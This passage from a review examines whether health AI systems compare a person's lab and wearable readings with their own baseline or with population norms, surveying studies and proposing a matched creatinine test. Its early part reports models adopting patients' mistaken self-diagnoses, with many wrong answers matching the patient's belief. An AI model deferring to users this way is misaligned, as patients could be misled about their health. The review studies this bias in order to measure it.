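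Accuracy fell in every model. GPT-4o dropped from 82% to 74%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 73% to 66%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. A share above 33% was likely anyway, because Zuo and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief.

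Instructions again did little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects improved accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about bias helped some models and hurt others, and telling them to separate objective from subjective information made four of the six models worse. Making the models' output less random didn't help.

Zuo and colleagues had more success when they passed the finished conversation to o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and let it choose the answer. This raised accuracy with the biased patients by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. They attribute the gain to separating the conversation from the diagnosis. But most of it probably came from using a stronger reasoning model, because o1-mini scored 85% when it handled the whole consultation itself, while no combination of o1-mini with another model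 scored above 76%. The patient's bias also lowered o1-mini's own accuracy by only 2 points. Current models are much stronger than the six from 2024, so they may well resist the bias better. Zuo and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated patients were unusually stubborn, holding to one wrong diagnosis throughout.

A patient who says "My creatinine is always 1.4, that's normal for me" is reporting a baseline and also making a self-diagnosis. The patient may know their usual level better than any doctor, and old results can confirm it. But whether that level is healthy is a medical judgement that the patient could easily get wrong, as with the steady fasting glucose of 140. A careful model would provisionally accept the history and then consider for itself whether the usual level is healthy.

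A claim about a person's usual readings needs more checking when it makes an abnormal result seem reassuring than when it makes a normal-looking result seem worrying. Suppose someone with a high spinal cord injury says that their systolic pressure is usually 100 and is now 125. Acting on a mistaken claim might waste a few minutes spent sitting up and looking for a trigger, but ignoring a correct one could be dangerous. Before agreeing that B's 1.4 is harmless, a model should check how many earlier results there are, whether B was well at the time, and whether a doctor has ever explained them.

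### Calculating the baseline in code

A model that has to work out a baseline from hundreds of rows can make mistakes in the arithmetic. The software in *AskWearables* takes that job away. One language model translates the user's question into a structured query without seeing any of the data. Ordinary tested code runs the query, a permission check decides how much detail to release, and a second language model answers from a short summary. The code handles baselines as follows:

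1. It picks one device for each measurement each day, so that a phone and a watch don't both count the same steps.
2. It leaves out days with less than 60% of the expected hours of data.
3. It takes the last 28 valid days from the same device (or at least 14, if there are fewer) and finds the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the values.
4. It calls a new value "within usual" if the value lies inside that range. Otherwise it divides the distance to the nearer end of the range by the range's width. Up to 0.5 is "slightly" above or below usual, up to 1.5 is "moderately", and anything more is "far".

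If the middle half of someone's resting heart rates runs from 58 to 62, the width is 4. A reading of 64 is then slightly above usual, 67 is moderately above and 69 is far above.

A model could easily misread these labels. By definition, about half of a stable person's daily readings fall outside the middle half. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 32% will be slightly above or below usual, 17% moderately and 0.7% far. A model that treated "moderately above usual" as a warning would raise far more false alarms than one that used a 95% personal reference interval.

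The short window also adapts quickly to a lasting change. If someone's resting heart rate rises by 10 beats per minute and stays there, after just over a week the new level makes up more than a quarter of the 28 days. The top of the range then starts to reach the new level, and the software begins to classify it as usual. Unlike the weighting formula and NORMA, the rule also doesn't use population data, so it can't detect a baseline that was unhealthy all along.

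*AskWearables* tested nine models on 100 questions about ten invented people. Each person had 45 days of data, and most of these records had a realistic flaw, such as missing days or a change of watch. The paper compared its own software with putting the whole record in the prompt and with giving the model unrestricted tools to fetch data.

| | Whole record | Unrestricted tools | *AskWearables* |
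|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 63% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, all questions | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, all questions | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| All nine models, "sleeping less than usual?" | 80% | 70% | 91% |

The software made a large difference to weak models and hardly any to the strongest. Only the last row tests a personal baseline, but it covers just ten invented people. Its answer key also defined "less than usual" by the quartiles of earlier nights, which is close to the software's own rule.

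On a separate public set of questions about wearable data, the strongest models did better with the raw record than through the software, which apparently withheld information they could have used well. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% of the answerable questions correctly from the whole record and 45% through the software, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 67% and 52%. The software most often failed by releasing only a yes or no when the question asked how many days met a condition. It also refused requests for "heart rate" when the user had permitted only resting heart rate. After the developers fixed these faults, six open models scored 55% on a new set of questions with either the whole record or the software.

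The second model, not the code, also determines which comparison the answer relies on. If someone asks whether a resting heart rate of 58 is normal, the summary can label the value "within usual range" for that person, but the second model could ignore the label and use the textbook range. The test question about sleep contained the word "usual", which largely settles which comparison to use. None of the 100 questions tested what a model does with the label when someone simply asks whether a value is normal.

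#### Google's agent compares with both

The data agent in Google's prototype plans an analysis, writes a Python program to carry it out, runs the program and corrects any errors. It has the user's daily measurements and logged workouts, and a table of population percentiles by age group and gender, so it can compare users with themselves, with similar people, or with both.

Heydari and colleagues graded the agent's plans on criteria such as the choice of time period, the handling of missing data and the fit with what the user wanted to know. The agent scored 76%, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.0 Flash without the added structure. The biggest gain was in checking whether there were enough data for the analysis, from 5% to 67%. The agent's programs passed 76% of 173 tests at the first attempt and 79% after retries. About one test in five still failed, and users can't easily tell that a baseline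 is wrong when it is given as a precise number.

One test of the medical agent assessed how personalised its answers were, using questions that mentioned the user's age, sex, race or existing illnesses. Lay raters judged the agent's answer more personalised than plain Gemini's in 72% of comparisons. But those details place the user in a narrower group, so the test doesn't cover the user's own usual values.

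To test the full system, Heydari and colleagues based 50 characters on real study participants and had Gemini play them. Twenty lay raters ranked the system first 49% of the time, ahead of a single agent (27%) and a version whose three agents worked separately (25%). Five health and coaching experts preferred it more strongly, rating its overall quality at 85%, compared with 65% for the single agent and 71% for the separate agents. The full system took about 205 seconds per reply, while the single agent took 36. The raters judged whole conversations, so their ratings can't show whether the system chose the right standard for a particular measurement.

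In the system's showcase conversation, a user asks what their biggest sleep problem is. The reply points out that deep sleep makes up 12.7% of their sleep, below a "recommended" 20–25%, and that their readiness score is below an ideal range. It doesn't mention what is usual for this user. That may be reasonable, because a question about one's biggest problem invites comparison with some standard of good sleep, as Fowler's request for a grade did. But if 12.7% had been this person's level for years and they felt rested, the number would be a weak reason to call it a problem. The reply ends by asking whether they feel rested, a question better asked before the diagnosis.

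### Keeping a lasting profile

A system that remembers the user doesn't have to establish their baseline again in every conversation. *Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an always-on health assistant built around such a memory. It would store the person's life events (a skipped lunch, a bad night), baselines, preferences and the treatments that had worked for them. It would compare their current state with their own baseline "rather than a population norm". Clinical guidelines and safety rules would sit in a separate store, so that a dangerous value could trigger an alert even if it was usual for that person. The paper is a blueprint, illustrated with a day in the life of someone with type 2 diabetes.

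One of their examples shows why the separate store matters. They describe a fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL as normal for the population but possibly unusual for someone whose baseline is 90. The personal comparison is sound, but 115 isn't normal, because US guidelines class 100 to 125 as prediabetes. Someone who had been at 115 for years would match their own baseline and still need advice.

The profile's contents are just as important. The memory in Google's prototype records goals, barriers and preferences, but also "insights" that its agents generate. An insight is a model's earlier opinion, the kind of context that Zeng and Zhang found could mislead a model. The running notes in RealICU also mix observations with opinions. With those notes, GPT-5.4 found many more of the patients' problems, but nearly half of its suggestions were potentially harmful.

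It's harder to say which notes were responsible. Gemini's reported scores for suggested actions match GPT-5.4's to three decimal places on two measures, which looks like a copying error. Deleting any one of the five kinds of notes also lowered Gemini's score to about the same level, between 51% and 56%. So the drop from 68% to 56% without the notes on how patients differed from the average may not be real.

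Zeng and Zhang tried to filter out the model's bad earlier assessments by checking them against the patient's measurements. Their rule compares the model's estimates with and without its earlier assessment, and keeps the one with the assessment only if the measurements have moved in the same direction since the last snapshot. Up to seven measurements count as one vote each. For example, a fall of at least 2 points in oxygen saturation is a vote for deterioration. When the rule required a margin of two votes, the share of changed estimates that were worse fell from 60% to 47%. But the rule kept the earlier assessment in under 6% of cases, and the average error was no lower than when the model was given no earlier assessments.

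Six of the seven votes compare patients with their own previous values, but the vote on breathing compares the rate with a population range of 12 to 20 breaths a minute. If someone with severe lung disease usually takes 24 breaths a minute and slows to 18, the rule counts this as an improvement, though they may be too exhausted to keep breathing fast enough.

A safer profile would record each measurement with its date, its device or laboratory and whether the person was well, and it would recalculate the baseline every time. Where it has to store a conclusion, it should store the reasons too. For example, "A creatinine of 1.4 is normal for B" was true because B was muscular and well. If the profile contains only that conclusion and B later loses muscle to a long illness, nothing in the profile will show a model that the conclusion no longer holds.

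## How can a system be tested for this bias?

Developers need a way to tell whether any of these remedies works. Existing benchmarks are little help because they rarely include cases where the model could use either a person's own baseline or a population norm.

### What existing benchmarks miss

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, examined eight benchmarks in which people ask about health data they have tracked themselves, such as sleep, steps or blood glucose. Six of the benchmarks have public questions, 53,587 in total, and the researchers sorted 27,801 examples by type. Lookups, aggregates and trends, such as "What was my step count yesterday?", made up 86.6%. Comparisons and correlations brought the share to 99.5%. Requests for advice based on the person's data, such as "Is my current diet healthy?", accounted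 for no more than about 0.3%. (A language model did much of the sorting, with an accuracy of about 90%, so the smallest shares are rough.)

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar distinguish two kinds of comparison. "How does my sleep compare to last month?" compares users with their own data, while asking how much sleep is recommended for their age relies on an external norm. Both questions specify the standard, so neither shows which standard a model would choose if someone asked only whether six hours of sleep is normal.

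The reusable benchmarks also score a single reply, so they can't test how a model uses the answer when it asks about earlier results. Another benchmark labelled questions that needed clarification "unanswerable".

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in six benchmarks of consumer health questions. Of 18,707 questions, 5.2% included laboratory results and 4.6% mentioned an older adult. Only 5.5% concerned managing a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. People with long medical records and unusual baselines are probably scarce in these benchmarks. The audit only counted topics, so it doesn't show whether models do worse on the neglected ones.

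### A matched test

The design below is an illustration with invented patients, not a published benchmark. It crosses whether a creatinine result is inside the reference interval of 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL with whether it has changed from the patient's baseline.

| | Same as baseline | Well above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the interval | 1.1 now, 1.1 for years: no concern | 1.1 now, 0.7 a week ago: possible kidney injury |
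| Outside the interval | 1.4 now, 1.4 for years: no new concern | 1.4 now, 0.9 a week ago: possible kidney injury |

The patient with a result of 1.1 has an average build, and the patient with 1.4 is muscular and healthy. Within each row, only the earlier results differ. A model that used only the reference interval would score 50%, because it would be right about the steady 1.1 and the rise to 1.4 but wrong about the other two cases.

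The prompt should ask what the person ought to do rather than whether the result is normal, because 1.1 is within the laboratory's normal interval. A good reply could say so and then add that the result has risen by more than half in a week and needs attention today. A reply would count as a flag if it tells the person that the result may indicate a problem needing prompt care. Suggesting a cystatin C test at person B's next routine visit wouldn't count.

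Three measures follow from the four cases:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of replies that flag a usual, harmless result outside the interval, such as the steady 1.4.
- The missed-change rate is the share of replies that don't flag a significant change inside the interval, such as the rise to 1.1.
- The shift in judgement is the change in the share of flagged replies when only the baseline changes.

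For a result of 1.1, the shift is

P(flag | result 1.1, baseline 0.7) − P(flag | result 1.1, baseline 1.1)

where P is the share of replies that flag the result. The ideal shift is 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores the baseline has a shift of zero. The calculation for 1.4 uses baselines of 0.9 and 1.4.

None of these measures is enough alone, as some simple strategies show:

| Strategy | Missed changes | False alarms | Shift | Steady fasting glucose of 140 |
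|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only population limits | 100% | 100% | 0 points | Flagged |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points | Flagged |
| Reassure everyone | 100% | 0% | 0 points | Missed |
| Look only for change | 0% | 0% | 100 points | Missed |
| Use the baseline and decision limits | 0% | 0% | 100 points | Flagged |

The last column is needed because a patient's baseline can be steady but unhealthy. Without such cases, a model could get a perfect score by reassuring every patient whose results hadn't changed. These cases need a separate error rate because mistakes on them are the opposite of population-norm bias.

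Real models sometimes behave like the second strategy. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, asked models whether a cancer drug suited a patient whose tumour had a particular mutation. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, endorsed the drug in 81.4% of cases where the mutation makes the tumour resistant to it and 82.3% of cases where the mutation makes the tumour sensitive. The model was agreeing in most cases regardless of the mutation's effect, rather than failing specifically on resistance.

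The comparison cases also have to be closely matched. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou matched cases on the strength of the evidence, MedGemma 4B appeared to distinguish resistance from sensitivity by 23 points. When they compared only mutations in the same gene, the gap fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance. A baseline test should likewise compare creatinine results only with other creatinine results. Otherwise a model might do well by knowing which tests tend to matter. Testers should also choose their measures in advance. Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose theirs after their planned analysis found little or no effect, and they call their findings exploratory.

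#### Varying the size of the change

A finer version would keep the result at 1.1 and lower the baseline in small steps from 1.1 to 0.6. The difference is within the reference change value for baselines down to about 0.97, and it meets the 1.5-times criterion for baselines below about 0.73. Between those two points, the rise is probably real, but doctors could reasonably disagree about its urgency, so these cases are better left out of the error rates. They can still be included in a plot of the share of cases flagged at each baseline. That share should rise as the baseline falls, and a flat line would mean that the model isn't using the baseline.

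#### Varying what the model knows

Each case needs three versions, one of which omits the baseline and gives only the new result. In that version, the two histories produce identical prompts, so there is no shift to measure. The test instead records whether the model asks for earlier results. If it does, a simulated patient can supply them, and the test scores the next reply.

In the second version, the patient states the baseline ("it's usually 0.7"), and in the third, the record contains dated laboratory results. A small shift when the baseline is documented would be the clearest evidence of population-norm bias. If the shift is large when the baseline is documented but small when the patient only states it, the model may be discounting what patients say. That is easier to justify for B, whose claim is reassuring, than for A, whose claim is worrying.

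### How an average hides the bias

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases. In 950 of them the person's baseline is ordinary, and a model gets 98% right. In the other 50 the baseline is atypical, and it gets 40% right. Its overall accuracy is (931 + 20) / 1,000, or 95.1%.

A second model that gets 95% right in both groups would score 95.0% overall. A leaderboard would rank it just below the first model, even though the first misjudges 30 of the 50 people with atypical baselines and the second misjudges two or three.

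Reporting the groups separately solves this, but 50 cases are too few for a precise figure. With 20 of 50 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. A test should therefore include many more atypical cases than a random sample of patients would. If an estimate for the general population is also needed, the results can be weighted afterwards.

### Are both versions of a case believable?

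A language model could quickly build thousands of matched cases by editing existing ones, but Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* how often this can fail. They gave six models 150 medical licensing questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. Each model then answered its own edited question. An edit was valid if it was plausible and limited, and if the model's answer changed to the target answer.

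Only 228 of 900 attempted edits (25.3%) were valid. In one success, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In one failure, a model changed a patient with inflamed bowels from a man to a woman, which made no difference to the answer. Edits like this, which were too weak to change the model's answer, made up 57.3% of the failures. Another 26.0% changed too much of the case. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid edits for only 10.0%. The best model, MedGemma 27B, produced valid edits for 63.3%.

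The study probably understates how well the models edit. The target answer was the first option that differed from the model's own, and some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small, realistic change. The same model wrote and answered each edited case, so a failure could mean a bad edit or a good edit that the model didn't respond to. Automated judges, mostly GPT-4o mini, assessed plausibility, and no clinicians checked their assessments.

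Rigid templates can also contradict the details of a case. In a second experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues put a demographic phrase in front of each question to see whether it changed the answer. The phrase usually defaulted to an age of 45, and one case described the same patient as a 45-year-old white man and, a few words later, as a 25-year-old woman. Answers changed in 20.3% of comparisons, but it is unclear how much of that was due to race or sex and how much to contradictory details.

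Creatinine histories can become inconsistent in the same way. Laboratories often print an estimated filtration rate beside the creatinine, so an editor who changes an old result from 1.1 to 0.7 has to recalculate that rate too. The editor may also have to remove an old note reading "kidney function stable". A baseline of 0.7 would be surprising in a very muscular man, so the two rows of the matched test use different patients. It would be safer to generate the numbers by program and have clinicians read both versions of each case.

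### Separating the baseline's effect from noise

Models can change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. *Compared to What?* changed the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and the model's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence flipped 14.1% of answers, so the gender result alone was not evidence that the model was sensitive to gender. Larger rewordings flipped more answers. For the question of whether a patient could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text flipped 6% of answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%.

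The matched test also needs a harmless edit about as large as the change in baseline. A tester could change three old sodium results from 139 to 141, or move the dates of the old creatinine tests by a day. If those edits alter the advice as much as lowering the baseline to 0.7 does, the model isn't responding to the baseline in particular.

Answers also vary when the same task is repeated. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same 50 hospital tasks five times each. With a typical amount of randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 22 of those tasks, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the scores did not reflect the variation. Both models had under ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so the rates may not apply to leading systems.

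Some testers measure how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same input again. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 cases through Gemini 3 Flash twice with the randomness setting at zero, because even that setting doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Random variation between runs can make a model appear to use a patient's baseline correctly. Suppose a model flags a creatinine of 1.1 in 60% of runs regardless of the patient's history. If a tester runs each version of the case once, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and half of those differences will be in the right direction. Running each version ten or twenty times and comparing the shares of flags avoids this mistake, because the average shift will be near zero. Testers still need to compare the results with those of a harmless edit, such as rewording. In *Compared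 to What?*, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded the model's variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 did not stand out from the effects of rewording.

### Writing the right answers

A language model that grades the replies may share the bias it is meant to detect. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family may overlook the tested model's errors and so inflate its score.

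Written criteria help only if they are specific. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. In a sample from HealthBench, clinical reviewers judged that about 80% of the errors would change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original and damaged answers often got the same rubric score, in one case despite a hundredfold error in a dose.

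In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that criteria for checking particular facts contributed most to separating difficult pairs. Without them, the share of these pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Specific criteria also depended less on what the grader already knew. For person A, a grader would need medical knowledge to judge whether an answer "interprets the creatinine correctly", but could check whether it "says that creatinine has risen from 0.7 to 1.1" just by reading it.

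*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* shows how to write many such criteria. The benchmark follows 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, through six stages of care. It has 941 decision points and 17,688 criteria, or about 19 per decision. Three specialists wrote reusable templates. The team then filled these in with a model's help, using only facts from each patient's record that were available at the time of the decision, and the specialists reviewed the results.

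Templates for the matched test could look like this:

| Template | Criterion for one patient |
|---|---|
| Says that the result has changed from [baseline] to [result] | Says that creatinine has risen from 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Recognises that [result] is usual for this person | Recognises that B's creatinine has been 1.4 for years |
| Says that [result] is unhealthy although it is unchanged | Says that a fasting glucose of 140 is in the diabetic range |

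The cancer benchmark also scores errors lower than omissions. A met criterion earns full credit, an omission earns nothing, and an error loses half a point. That distinction would be useful here because omitting A's earlier creatinine of 0.7 is a different fault from calling the level stable.

A language model graded the responses. In a sample of 108, it agreed with individual experts on 80.1% of criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 84.0%. Agreement was lowest, at about 69% in both comparisons, on criteria about the patient's current state and whether the evidence was sufficient. Judging whether a baseline is well established is a similar task, so the matched test would need human graders for at least some criteria.

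The same benchmark used three prompts for each decision, with the records and criteria fixed. A broad request to assess the patient and decide the next step lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points compared with a request that specified the task. A detailed checklist raised quality slightly in most models, but 28 of the 30 made more claims that were unsupported by the record or otherwise contradicted it. A baseline test should therefore include both an open question and an instruction to compare with earlier results. The difference in performance would show how much a model depends on the user knowing what to ask for.

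Filling in templates by rule can produce wrong answer keys. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou extracted cases from databases of mutations, a simple reading of one entry made the drug ponatinib look unsuitable for a mutation that it is used to treat. A model would have lost marks for a correct answer, so they removed such entries. A creatinine rule could go wrong in a similar way. A rise from 0.5 in late pregnancy to 0.8 several months after the birth is a 1.6-fold increase, but it is probably a return to normal. A program that ignored the dates and the pregnancy would list it as a kidney injury.

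### Comparing models with clinicians

A missed-change rate of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors miss the same changes. *Utilization of biological variation data in the interpretation of laboratory test results* (Emre, Karpuzoglu and colleagues, 2020) reports how 399 clinicians in Turkey answered similar questions. In one, a patient's cholesterol had risen from 140 to 190 mg/dL in three months. Like A's, this change stayed inside the interval, which had an upper limit of 200. Of the clinicians, 20.6% dismissed the change. Most of the others thought it could be significant and attributed it to diet, drugs or similar causes.

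None of the 399 clinicians used the reference change value, either for the cholesterol or for a liver enzyme that had risen from 40 to 60, past its upper limit of 45. So clinicians may not be good graders for the matched test. The people who write the answer key should first agree on how large a change must be to count, perhaps with a laboratory specialist's help. A separate group of clinicians who haven't been told this threshold should take the test alongside the models. Cases on which this group disagrees may reveal faults in the answer key.

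Emre and colleagues asked only about results that had changed, so their survey can't give a false-alarm rate. The interviewers also read out both results and asked about the difference, so the clinicians didn't have to find the earlier one themselves. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same full record and the same open question, and count how often each found the old result of 0.7.
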